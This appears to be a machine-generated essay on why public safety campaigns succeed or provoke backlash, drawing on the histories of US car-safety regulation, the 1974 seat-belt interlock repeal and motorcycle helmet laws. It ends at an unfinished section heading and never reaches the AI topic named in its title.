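# When Public Safety Campaigns Against a Technology Succeed or Provoke Backlash: Cars, Cigarettes, Drugs and AI

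## What counts as success or backlash for a safety campaign?

A safety campaign is an organized public effort to make a government regulate a dangerous product or technology, or to make its producers change or withdraw it. Around 1900, campaigners persuaded more than a dozen American states to ban the sale of cigarettes, but the states had repealed every ban by 1927. A later campaign, which grew out of the medical research of the 1950s, won warning labels, limits on advertising and smoke-free workplaces, all of which are still in place. Congress tightened the law on medicines in 1938 and again in 1962, both times after a drug disaster, and began to regulate the design of cars in 1966. In 1974 it ended the requirement for a device that stopped drivers from starting a car unbuckled, because drivers detested the device.

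### What a campaign can win and lose

Success can mean that a campaign wins a law, that the regulation it won is still in force and enforced many years later, or that the harm itself falls, so that fewer people die in cars or from smoking. Each can happen without the others. Congress passed the car-safety law in 1966, yet at the end of 1974 the agency in charge had no strategy for bringing automatic restraints such as air bags to market, according to an abstract at NCJRS, the US Justice Department's research library. Canada banned flavoured little cigars in 2009, but manufacturers kept the flavours on sale by making the cigars slightly heavier than the law's limit. Smoking in the United States had been falling for more than thirty years when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over cigarettes, also in 2009.

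Failure also takes separate forms. Legislators may reverse the rule, views of the risk may polarize along party or cultural lines, or the critics may lose credibility, so that people discount their next warning too. Two health-insurance laws show that reversal and polarization can occur separately. In 1989 Congress repealed a Medicare expansion it had passed the year before, and both parties voted for the repeal. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 split the parties for a decade but stayed law. The federal workplace-safety agency lost credibility through ridicule, but its statute survived. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, recalls that the agency got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats, and for a booklet warning farmers about slipping on manure, than for any of its more important actions.

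Backlash is a strong negative reaction to a campaign or rule that reverses it, weakens it or turns people against its supporters. In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik (2022) defines it more loosely as any widely noticed resistance to a policy change or attempted change, even if the policy survives intact. This definition is easier to apply at the time but less useful afterwards, since almost any rule that costs somebody money will meet some resistance. Patashnik also doubts that anyone can sort backlashes neatly into popular anger and organized opposition (resistance that groups with something to lose plan and pay for), because the cases he has studied are usually a mixture.

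Sociologists have had similar trouble with the word "success". *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of the field, describes how scholars gave up asking whether a movement had achieved its stated program. A movement with far-reaching goals can miss them all and still win a good deal for the people it speaks for. The review's recurring example is the Townsend Plan, a Depression-era organization that demanded pensions of $200 a month for the elderly. Congress never granted the $200, but legislators whom the organization had endorsed raised spending on old-age programs. The demand quickly brought in almost a million members, but opponents then used it to turn the public against the more modest pension bills that the organization was actually sponsoring.

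### Why safety laws are hard to pass

Suppose a safer steering column adds $20 to the cost of a car and would save 500 lives a year among 100 million drivers. A company that sells two million cars a year stands to lose $40 million a year, which is ample reason to hire lobbyists. Each driver's yearly chance of dying would fall by only one in 200,000, which gives a driver little reason to take a day off work to lobby for the part. Each driver can also leave the lobbying to others, since drivers who don't lobby get the safer car too. The economist Mancur Olson made this free-rider problem famous in 1965.

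James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, made the asymmetry part of a general scheme that sorts policies by whether people perceive the costs and the benefits as falling on a few or on many. He first set it out in 1973, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson*, and applied it to regulatory agencies in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the book DeLong was reviewing.

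| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Creation of Social Security, 1935 |
| Few | Few | Interest group politics | Workplace safety, with unions against employers |
| Many | Few | Client politics | Airline regulation from 1938, which shielded airlines from competition |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety, drug safety |

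Safety law mostly sits in the bottom row, where the losers have organized and the winners have not. Overcoming that imbalance takes a political entrepreneur, someone who speaks for people who will not organize themselves, and Wilson named the row after that role. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), takes Ralph Nader, the lawyer who attacked the car industry in the 1960s, as the model. Organizing millions of consumers was close to impossible, so Nader instead labeled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer. Reporters spread the labels and election challengers used them. After this had happened a few times, the mere possibility of being labeled anti-consumer worried legislators.

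A campaign that wins a law may not have lasting success. Melnick recounts Marver Bernstein's 1955 argument that regulation comes out of brief bursts of public agitation. In this account, the public then loses interest while the industry stays engaged, so the agency gradually gives in to the companies it regulates. Political scientists call this capture. Melnick thinks the theory is incomplete, and his evidence is fairly strong. Reformers of the 1960s and 1970s had read about capture and wrote their statutes to prevent it, with detailed rules, strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue. The Environmental Protection Agency remained an adversary of the industries it regulated, and its rules grew stricter over time.

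One objection to Wilson's scheme, which DeLong relays from the law professor Peter Schuck, is that often no one knows in advance how the costs and benefits will fall. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter from a Princeton course on political analysis, drops Wilson's categories on the ground that the spread of costs and benefits is itself a result of politics. It considers only whether each side is organized. That seems the better test for a safety campaign, because a campaign can change whether a side is organized. Wilson's categories are still useful for guessing who will get involved in a dispute.

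### How a disaster opens the way

If the unorganized usually lose, we need to explain why the exceptions happen when they do. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams of problems, proposals, and politics. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood, and who holds office. The streams sometimes meet for a short time, which Kingdon calls a policy window. The people he calls policy entrepreneurs, who have often promoted a proposal for years, can then attach it to the problem of the day, but they miss the window if they have no proposal ready.

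Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines one thing that opens policy windows, the focusing event. This is a sudden, fairly rare event that does visible harm, or hints at greater harm to come, in a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn about at roughly the same time. Because they learn about it together, the industry loses its usual head start. A poisoned batch of medicine fits this definition well, but lung cancer fits it badly because it develops gradually. Birkland also found that American earthquakes tended to lead to debate about prevention and hurricanes to debate about relief, in large part because earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers with proposals to push.

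Opponents also know that a shock opens only a temporary window for action. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, they usually try to delay by calling for more study, warning against deciding in the heat of the moment, and waiting for the public's attention to drift.

A policy window can open without a disaster. *Opening windows and closing gaps* applies Kingdon's framework to the Canadian ban on flavoured tobacco. Health groups had already united around protecting young people, but the government had taken no formal action. The window opened when the Conservatives made protecting mothers and children part of an election campaign. *The Perfect Storm* describes how tobacco lobbyists in Mexico kept bills from leaving the health committees for years. Meanwhile, advocates ran surveys, won local smoke-free laws and built relationships with journalists, and a national law eventually followed.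 These are two cases, in countries with quite different legislatures, but they suggest that preparation matters more than a sudden shock.

### What makes a reform last, and what provokes opposition

Patashnik's earlier book, *Reforms at Risk*, follows six reforms after they became law. They are of the most fragile sort, which Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes as those made for the general public without powerful groups behind them. (Kelman is not a neutral reader, since he led one of the six, an overhaul of federal purchasing in the 1990s.) According to Brown University's summary, Patashnik finds that the reforms that last destroy the old "policy subsystem", the settled arrangement of officials and interest groups that ran the field. They also create positive feedback. Once companies and agencies have rebuilt themselves around a rule, they have reasons to keep it, and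 going back becomes expensive. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik also stressed design, because opponents who lose in the legislature will try again before another body or under the next officials, and a good law leaves them little room to do so.

Industry sometimes comes to defend a rule it fought. Melnick cites American producers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, who endorsed the international treaty against CFCs once they saw that it would bring them windfall profits. He warns against reading too much into such cases, because the companies changed their position slowly, Congress later taxed the windfall away, and business allies of this kind can rarely start a policy or sustain it alone.

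The Medicare expansion that Congress repealed in 1989 had almost none of this support. Officials and policy specialists proposed it, and the elderly had not asked for it. Better-off pensioners had to pay higher premiums to cover poorer ones. The IBM Center for The Business of Government, in its account of Patashnik's work, stresses that they also had to start paying before they saw the benefits. No one fought to keep the program because no one had yet made plans or investments that depended on it.

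Patashnik (2023) argues in *Countermobilization* that a policy invites backlash when it imposes losses, overreaches, or challenges arrangements to which people are strongly attached. Opponents also need the means to act, such as an organization or a sympathetic party, and partisan polarization has made these much easier to find. Conservatives made no effort to repeal Medicare after Congress created it in 1965, whereas today the losing party has a strong incentive to keep fighting. To measure the change, Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy, published between 1960 and 2019, that mention "backlash". The most appeared in 1964 and 1966, when the subject was mostly civil rights. The next three highest years were 2016, 2017 and 2019, when the articles covered health, trade, immigration and many other subjects. Because this is a count of one word in one newspaper, part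 of the rise may reflect a fashion in vocabulary, though that less easily explains the spread across subjects.

Who feels the loss depends partly on the form of the rule. Rules on makers tell companies how to build or test a product, and rules on users tell people how to behave. A crash standard for steering columns falls on a handful of manufacturers, who will fight it through lobbyists and courts, while drivers pay a little more for a car and never notice. A seat-belt law costs manufacturers nothing but affects every driver on every trip. So rules on makers tend to meet organized opposition, while rules on users risk annoying the public. The seat-belt interlock, which Congress threw out in 1974, was formally a rule on makers, but drivers experienced it as a rule on them.

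Preemption matters just as much to how long a rule lasts and how much good it does. A law preempts when it bars lower governments from passing their own, often stricter, rules. A manufacturer facing fifty different state standards may prefer a single national one, and may accept it in exchange for preemption. Campaigners then get a law that may last for decades, but if the national standard is weak, they can no longer win stronger ones in the states.

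### The trouble with famous cases

Most of this theory rests on a few episodes, nearly all American, that scholars chose because they were famous. Amenta and colleagues collected 45 articles, published in leading sociology journals between 2001 and 2009, that examined 54 movements or movement organizations. All but four of the 54 had some positive effect on politics, but 22 came from the civil rights and feminist movements alone. Only 3 of the 24 analyses of the three most prominent movements (labor, African American civil rights and feminism) found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements, including one that found a movement had hurt its own cause. Campaigns too small for sociologists to have studied are missing from the sample.

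It is harder to work out what would have happened without the campaign. Some scholars, such as Frances Fox Piven, credit movements with most important political change, while others, such as Theda Skocpol, think that movements apart from labor have mattered little compared with parties and institutions. Amenta and colleagues conclude that existing research cannot settle the disagreement. Of the 50 movements in their review with a positive effect, 47 had an effect that varied with something else, most often which party held power. Successful campaigns tend to coincide with favorable public opinion, a disaster and a sympathetic committee chairman, and separating the effects of each takes detailed archival work. The review suggests looking for evidence that campaigners changed leaders' plans, the content of a bill, the votes of key legislators, or the speed and manner of enforcement. Experiments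 can isolate the effect of a single message, but they can't reproduce ten years of lobbying.

The review is also a poor match for product safety because it covers movements that mobilize ordinary citizens for sustained action, and Nader had no members in 1965. According to the review, movements struggle where large material stakes are involved, which fits both cars and cigarettes.

One proposed remedy is to compare historically similar campaigns that ended very differently. Car safety and tobacco both allow this comparison. American drivers rejected the seat-belt interlock, but within about fifteen years most states had seat-belt laws. The cigarette bans of the early twentieth century collapsed, but the restrictions that followed the research of the 1950s lasted.

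## Why did the United States begin to regulate car design in 1966, and how much of that lasted?

Before 1966 the federal government regulated the safety of trains, ships and airplanes but left cars to the states, and more than half the states had no law on vehicle inspection. Safety campaigns dealt with roads and drivers, and advocates often blamed accidents on "the nut behind the wheel". Carmakers gladly supported these campaigns because they didn't require them to redesign their cars.

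### From the driver to the car

The idea that displaced this view came from aviation. Hugh DeHaven, who began a program of crash research at Cornell University in 1940, wondered why people sometimes survive falls from great heights, and went on to study survivors of plane crashes. He concluded that a body held firmly in place fares far better than one that is thrown about. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979) traces the idea from planes to cars. In 1953 the Cornell group began collecting data in parts of three states, where highway patrolmen and doctors filled in detailed forms on every wreck. Its report of December 1954 found that ejection from the car more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Most people had believed that a crash victim was better off outside the car.

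The Cornell work separated the causes of crashes from the causes of injury in a crash. Injury depends largely on how door latches, steering wheels and belts are engineered. Doctors took this up quickly. The American Medical Association asked carmakers in 1954 to consider putting belts in every car, and in November 1955 one of its delegates introduced a resolution calling for federal regulation.

Ford tried to sell safety with its 1956 models. Robert McNamara, who ran the company's Ford division, gave them stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash, and offered seat belts and padding as options. The company set aside a third of its nearly $22 million advertising budget to promote safety. Chevrolet, which belonged to General Motors (GM), outsold Ford that year, and by late summer Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned safety. The industry concluded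 from this that safety doesn't sell.

Ronan thinks the industry was wrong. Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while industry sales fell by about a quarter. Between one in nine and one in seven buyers ordered belts, and Ford couldn't get enough buckles. Ronan was writing for the agency that regulates cars and relied partly on Ford's press releases, which is reason for some caution about his account. A steady market share also doesn't show that safety helped, but these figures give little sign that the campaign drove customers away. Ronan also relays Ralph Nader's account that GM executives pressed Ford to stop. Whatever the reason, carmakers largely gave up competing on safety for a decade, which left regulation as the obvious alternative. McNamara had warned colleagues that this would happen.

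In April 1959 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant secretary of labor, published "Epidemic on the Highways", which stressed that engineers already knew how to make cars safer. Nader published a similar article the same month, and Moynihan hired him as a consultant in 1964 at $50 a day.

### Hearings, a book and some detectives

On March 22, 1965, Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Democrat who had promoted traffic safety as governor of Connecticut, opened hearings on what the federal government was doing about road deaths. Nader advised the subcommittee without pay while finishing a book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which came out that November. It argued that the car and insurance industries paid for the whole safety establishment as a cheap substitute for building safer vehicles. It also singled out GM's Chevrolet Corvair, and the accuracy of that criticism was later disputed. *A Moment in Time*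 (Weingroff, 2021), a Federal Highway Administration history, describes the book at this stage as a steady but not spectacular seller.

Shortly before the book appeared, GM had hired a lawyer, who engaged private detectives to find something that would discredit Nader. The detectives asked Nader's friends and relatives why he wasn't married and whether he was anti-Semitic, since his parents came from Lebanon. Nader testified on February 10, 1966. The next day two men came to the Capitol looking for him, and a suspicious guard alerted the police. When the subcommittee's staff director heard about it, he told Ribicoff that a strong safety bill was now virtually certain to pass.

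GM admitted to a "routine investigation" of Nader on March 9. On March 22 James Roche, GM's head, apologized to him at a nationally televised hearing, though Roche said he had not known about the investigation until newspapers reported it. The book became a bestseller. Nader sued, and in 1970 GM settled for $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Nader promised to spend whatever remained after expenses on monitoring GM.

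Congress acted quickly after the broadcast. The Senate passed the motor vehicle bill 76 to 0 on June 24, the House passed its version 317 to 0 on August 17, and the House then approved the final text 365 to 0. President Lyndon Johnson signed it on September 9, 1966, along with an act that funded state highway safety programs. The motor vehicle act required the government to issue safety standards for new cars, banned the sale of cars that failed them, and made manufacturers notify owners of safety defects.

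### Why Congress acted

The push for federal car safety legislation began before Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which usually gets the credit. Ribicoff's hearings started eight months before the book appeared, and Johnson endorsed traffic safety legislation in his State of the Union address in January 1966, when it was still selling modestly. Nader himself played a larger part than the book did, since he had also worked for Moynihan and for Ribicoff's subcommittee. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* counts 11 hearings and 46 witnesses over the year, and most of that work did not depend on anyone having read Nader's book.

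The scandal may explain why the law was so strong, but it can't explain why there was a bill, because Johnson sent one to Congress on March 2, a week before GM's admission. Johnson's bill let the Commerce Secretary decide whether to set standards at all, and would not have required new safety features before the 1970s models. Congress made the standards mandatory and wanted the first ones by January 31, 1967. When the two chambers reconciled their bills, the stronger House version mostly prevailed. *Automotive News*, the trade paper, called the result much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier. Congress would probably have tightened the bill somewhat without the scandal, since Ribicoff objected to the slow timetable on its own merits. But probably few legislators wanted to side with GM just after it had apologized for its detectives.

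The GM affair served as what Birkland calls a focusing event. Road accidents killed 49,000 Americans in 1965, but only a few at a time and all over the country, so people never heard about all the deaths at once. The televised hearing drew the attention of the public and Congress to the problem at the same time.

Congress had something to enact because experts had already done the groundwork. Researchers had spent more than a decade learning which parts of a car injure people, and Congress could tell the new agency to base its first standards on existing ones. This preparation doesn't explain the timing, though, since most of the remedies were ready by 1955. President Johnson's backing put car safety on the agenda of a Congress already passing ambitious social legislation, but he didn't push Congress further than it wanted to go, since it toughened his bill.

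Regulating car design also didn't require drivers to change their habits. Nader told the senators that people will always make mistakes, look out of the window or drive drunk, and that a crashworthy car is a "second line of defense" for them and for whoever they hit. The companies that would have to change had few supporters that spring. The law lost its advantage with drivers when the seat-belt interlock was introduced, and in 1974 Congress gave itself a veto over further safety rules. Design rules would have been just as easy on drivers in 1956, so this can't explain why the law passed in 1966, but it helps explain why nobody voted against it.

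Most likely, some federal law was coming in 1966 or soon after, and GM's detectives made it tougher. This judgment rests on the order of events, because there is only one case and nothing to compare it with.

### Why the agency turned from rules to recalls

Congress wanted the new agency, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) at the end of 1970, to set performance standards that manufacturers could meet only by developing equipment they would not otherwise have built. Lawyers call this strategy technology forcing. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) traces what became of it.

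Companies could challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it. NHTSA lost six of the ten cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978, including those on its two most ambitious standards, for automatic crash protection and for antilock truck brakes. Judges wanted real-world proof that a technology was practicable, which the agency rarely had because it was trying to force the adoption of technologies that hardly anyone used yet. In the crash-protection case, which Chrysler brought in 1972, the court found that the agency had not described its test dummy precisely enough.

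The same courts gave NHTSA wide latitude on recalls, which Congress had added to the 1966 act almost as an afterthought. To order one, the agency needed only to show that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed. It didn't have to show why they failed or that the failures had caused any accidents. The 1974 amendments that banned the interlock also strengthened the recall power. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to over 39 million in 1976–80 and about 147 million in 2011–15.

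Mashaw and Harfst doubt that the recalls do much good. Defects cause only about one percent of crashes, and NHTSA has never compared the program's benefits with its costs, which they put at roughly $4 billion a year. They do cite one econometric study, by Bae and Benitez-Silva, which estimates that recalling a model reduces its accidents by about ten percent. Even so, Congress wanted a new generation of safer cars, and recalls only repair existing models, many of which have trivial faults.

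*Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013), given to a Senate subcommittee, argues that it is mostly wrong to say court defeats made NHTSA retreat from rulemaking. NHTSA won outright in 61 percent of the cases Coglianese could find since 1967. In the four years after its worst defeats, which came in 1972, it issued an average of 56 final rules a year, slightly more than before. Proposals for new rules fell steeply only after Congress overrode the agency on the seat-belt interlock in October 1974. Coglianese also suggests that a new agency tends to write most of its rules early, and points out that NHTSA's operating and research budget shrank from 1972. Many of the recalls in the totals came from manufacturers acting without an NHTSA investigation.

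Coglianese seems to be right about the timing, and his evidence suggests that angry drivers may have damaged the agency more than the industry's lawyers did. But the number of rules is a poor measure of what they achieved. In a 2004 review that Mashaw and Harfst cite, NHTSA could link only 10 of 43 active standards to any lives saved. Seven standards from the early 1970s or before accounted for 97.5 percent of the lives saved by rules in 2002. Coglianese notes that the cost of the standards per car nearly tripled between the 1970s and the 1990s, but nearly all of the increase after 1974 came from air bags and a tougher side-impact test.

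Rulemaking picked up again after about 2002, mostly because Congress ordered it. The rule on electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, shows how rulemaking had changed. NHTSA finished the rule in 2007, seven months after proposing it, and estimated that putting the system in every light vehicle would save between 5,300 and 9,600 lives a year. Manufacturers were already fitting it to 29 percent of new vehicles and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011, and 98 percent of the systems on the road met the new standard. NHTSA credited the rule itself with saving at most 2,534 lives a year, assuming that carmakers would otherwise have stopped at 71 percent. Mashaw and Harfst extend the trend and think that, without the rule, every new car would have had the system by 2015 at the latest.

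Manufacturers don't sue over rules that require what they already do, so these standards are very secure. The 1966 act, the early standards and the recall power are all still in force, and Congress has only strengthened the recall power. But the agency has largely stopped forcing companies to develop technology they don't want to develop. Mashaw and Harfst regard this as a sensible adaptation by regulators under pressure from every side, though they say that waiting for the industry probably led to more deaths during the long fight over air bags.

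### How many lives?

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated for NHTSA that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, rising from 115 in the first year to 27,621 in the last. Kahane used the number of deaths that occurred and the agency's estimates of how well each device works to calculate how many more people would have died without it. For example, if a belt halves the risk of dying in a crash, then for every 100 people who died wearing one, another 100 would have died without it.

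Over the same period, deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile traveled fell by 81 percent. Mashaw and Harfst calculate from Kahane's figures that about 73 percent of the fall since 1966 would have happened without the equipment, because of better roads, better trauma care, less drunk driving and other changes. Even so, NHTSA estimates that without the equipment the 2012 rate would have been 1.96 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 0.82, which means the equipment prevented more than half of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred that year.

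It is harder to say how much of this the law achieved. Kahane counts lives saved by equipment, whether or not a rule required it. Mashaw and Harfst point out that 14 of 18 life-saving technologies were already in at least half of new cars when the relevant standard took effect. However, nine of the 14 belong to the first batch of standards, which Congress had told the agency to take from existing ones. Some of the earlier adoption was also not voluntary, since states required seat belts before the federal government did, as Robertson (1977) notes in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. Nobody can say how many carmakers would have kept installing the equipment, or improved it, without federal rules.

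A later NHTSA report, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, with benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of about $1 trillion. The agency is evaluating its own standards, and it remains uncertain what carmakers would have done without them. But even a tenth of the estimated benefits would exceed the entire cost.

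### Did drivers cancel the gains?

All of these estimates start from the crashes that happened, but the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules also affected the number of crashes by changing how people drive. A seat belt or padded dashboard makes a crash less likely to kill the driver, so some people will drive faster or less carefully. If the equipment halves a driver's risk of dying in a crash but drivers crash twice as often, just as many drivers die, and pedestrians, whom the equipment doesn't protect, are worse off.

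In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman found evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking after the rules came in. Robertson describes Peltzman as finding that more deaths outside the car offset the gains inside it, but in a later interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalled finding more accidents, each less harmful on average, and no change in the number of driver deaths. On either account, the 1966 regulations had saved almost nobody on balance.

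Later work with the same kind of data mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct effect of the safety devices far outweighed it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering's *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006) points out that most tests have found some offsetting but relied on totals for whole states or the whole country, which are a poor guide to individual drivers' behavior.

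The clearest evidence that safer cars lead to riskier driving comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One from 1963 to 1973, found that drivers grew more reckless as their cars grew safer, and that the number of driver casualties stayed about the same as a result. Racing drivers earn their living by using any extra safety to go faster, so the study is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size on ordinary roads.

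Peltzman now calls his 1975 work "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He stands by the theory, which he says his critics accept, but considers the size of the effect an open question in each case. Judging by later evidence, changes in driving probably offset some of the safety gain from the 1966 rules, but most of it remained. Peltzman never advised against wearing seat belts, which account for 329,715 of the 613,501 lives saved in Kahane's total. Cars had belts long before most people wore them, and the largest gains came only when states began to require drivers to use them.

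## Why did drivers reject the seat-belt interlock and later accept seat-belt laws?

New American cars had to have lap and shoulder belts from 1968, but few people wore them. Around 1971 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers run, watched more than 4,000 drivers of recent models. Only 16 percent of drivers in large cities and 9 percent in small ones wore a lap belt.

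Advertisements and warnings did little to raise belt use. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of the airbag, describes a 1972 experiment in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) showed belt advertisements in prime time to half of 13,000 cable-television subscribers, as often as a major advertiser would. These viewers wore belts no more than the others did. From January 1972, new cars also had to buzz and flash a light for a minute if the people in front had not buckled up. IIHS found 18 percent of drivers belted in cars with the warning and 16 percent in cars without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

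### A compromise that almost nobody wanted

NHTSA concluded that protection should not depend on the driver's cooperation, so it wanted carmakers to install passive restraints, which at the time meant airbags. Henry Ford II took the industry's objections to President Richard Nixon in 1971. According to Representative John Moss, the White House then intervened, which led the agency to let carmakers install ordinary belts with an ignition interlock instead.

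The interlock kept the engine from starting until the driver and any front-seat passenger had buckled up, and a warning sounded if either unbuckled during the trip. Drivers had silenced earlier seat-belt buzzers by leaving the belt fastened behind the seat or knotting it so that it stayed out of its reel. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), researchers expected the interlock to prevent both tricks.

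NHTSA intended the interlock as a stopgap until passive restraints became compulsory a few years later. The court's ruling in the Chrysler case, in December 1972, upset this plan. The court accepted that the agency could force new technology and prefer airbags to belts, but it objected to the test dummy, whose neck bent too little. The agency therefore had to revise the crash test before it could require passive restraints. NHTSA settled on a better dummy in August 1973, too late for most 1974 models. GM said it could put airbags in only 50,000 cars that year, and the interlock became the industry's usual way to comply.

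GM, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat had asked NHTSA to drop the interlock because they expected it to break down and annoy customers. A federal advisory committee also opposed it. Ford did not object officially but worried about how the public would react. NHTSA answered that these fears were speculative and that quality control was the manufacturers' responsibility.

### How Congress killed the interlock

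The interlock did get more people to wear belts. IIHS found 44 percent of 606 city drivers wearing both lap and shoulder belts in cars with the interlock, against 8 percent of 2,246 drivers in cars with only the buzzer. GM's observers counted 55 percent wearing the shoulder belt in 1974 cars around Detroit. Albaum sat on the IIHS board and worked for an insurer that campaigned for airbags, but the carmaker and the insurers agree on this point. Still, about half of drivers were getting around a device that was supposed to be unavoidable, many by disconnecting it, often with a mechanic's help.

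Complaints began as soon as the 1974 models went on sale. By October 19, 1973, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters, and it estimated that over 98 percent of them opposed the interlock as inconvenient or as an infringement of individual rights. Newspapers ran stories about interlocks that malfunctioned, and dealers said the device was costing them sales. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw told Roos (2020), in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*, that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", Nixon's removal of the Watergate prosecutor that October. Letters come from the angriest people, though, and when IIHS surveyed owners of 1974 cars, at least 29 percent named the interlock among the features they liked least, which suggests that many others merely put up with it.

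On August 12, 1974, Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, asked the House to ban the interlock. Members told stories of stranded motorists and spoke about freedom of choice, and the amendment passed 339 to 49. Moss, the amendment's strongest opponent, made little effort to save the interlock and focused on protecting the airbag, because the amendment would also have required NHTSA to let carmakers choose belts instead of airbags. Few members seemed aware of that part, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. The Senate voted 64 to 21 for a similar ban in September.

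President Gerald Ford signed the final version on October 28. According to a summary of the bill at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, it barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the car was started, and from accepting either as a way of meeting its standard. Under the bill, any rule requiring airbags would have to go to Congress, which could block it within 60 days.

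The anger was mostly spontaneous, but people with other aims made use of it. While the bill was before Congress, the heads of GM and Ford called for ending the interlock along with other safety and pollution rules that raised car prices. The backlash also hurt policies that had not annoyed anybody. In 1973 Congress had offered states up to 25 percent more highway-safety money if they made belt use compulsory, but it withdrew the offer in late 1974. NHTSA cited the interlock debate as a reason to delay its airbag rule, and Albaum thinks the episode delayed airbags by ten years.

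From 1975, a warning light lasting four to eight seconds replaced the interlock. *The Detroit Bureau*, an automotive news site, later suggested that the country had suffered some 175,000 unnecessary deaths in the 35 years since it gave up the device. The site offers this as a rough guess, and it is probably too high, because drivers were already disconnecting interlocks in the first year and would have had decades to get better at it. The limit on buzzers stayed in force until 2012. The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* still bars the government from requiring an interlock.

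### Helmet laws and the states

Motorcyclists defeated a safety rule in the same years, but in a different way. In 1967 the Department of Transportation told states to make riders wear helmets or risk losing federal highway money. By 1975, according to Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 47 states and the District of Columbia had laws covering every rider. That July the department moved to withhold all highway-safety funds and a tenth of federal highway aid from the other three states, California, Illinois and Utah. Congress thought this too harsh, and in May 1976 it took away the department's power to penalize states that let adults ride without helmets.

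Congress apparently expected the states to keep their helmet laws anyway, according to Lynn (1978), in *Repeal and Modification of Mandatory Motorcycle Helmet Legislation*, a report for Virginia's highway-safety office. But by 1978 half the states had repealed them or limited them to young riders. Lynn asked safety officials in the states that had repealed their laws what had happened, and officials in every one mentioned the lobby against helmets. Its best-known group was ABATE, the American Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactment. Its members packed committee hearings, wrote to and visited legislators, and held large demonstrations. They also submitted home-made research, including a claim that helmets cause ear calluses that could turn into cancer. Legislators did not necessarily believe it, but they had no time to check it, and it made the real evidence look disputed.

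The officials had an interest in blaming a lobby for their own defeat, but polls suggest they were largely right. In Virginia, 92 percent of nonriders and 81 percent of riders supported the state's helmet law, which covered all riders. In Wisconsin, 98 percent of car drivers and 62 percent of motorcyclists wanted a compulsory law. Among Utah's riders, however, only 29 percent wanted a law that applied at all speeds.

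These polls measured how many people supported a helmet law, but the repeals depended more on how strongly people felt. As Olson's argument would predict, the large majority in favor had little reason to lobby, while some riders hated wearing a helmet and already belonged to clubs. *Paternalism and its discontents* (Jones and Bayer, 2007) stresses the appeal to individual liberty, which did shape the debate. But opponents of seat-belt laws also appealed to liberty, and those laws lasted, so liberty can't be the whole explanation.

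Motorcycle deaths rose after states repealed their helmet laws. Rhode Island, which repealed its law in May 1975, had 10 motorcycle deaths that year and 19 the next. These counts are misleading on their own because the number of registered motorcycles was also rising steeply, from under 600,000 in 1960 to about 5.7 million in 1980, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. To account for this, *The repeal of helmet use laws and increased motorcyclist mortality* (Watson, Zador and Wilks, 1980) matched each state that had repealed or weakened its law with others in its region. Their 1981 paper, *Helmet use, helmet use laws, and motorcyclist fatalities*, estimated that repeal raised fatal injuries by about 40 percent. Other estimates range from about 10 to 33 percent.

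Congress later restored a financial incentive for helmet laws but ended it in 1995, and the number of states with such laws fell again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety*. Only 17 states and the District of Columbia now require helmets for all riders. Teoh (2025) estimates in *The human cost of allowing unhelmeted motorcycling in the United States* that 22,058 fewer motorcyclists would have died between 1976 and 2022 if every state had required all riders to wear helmets throughout that period.

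### The airbag bargain

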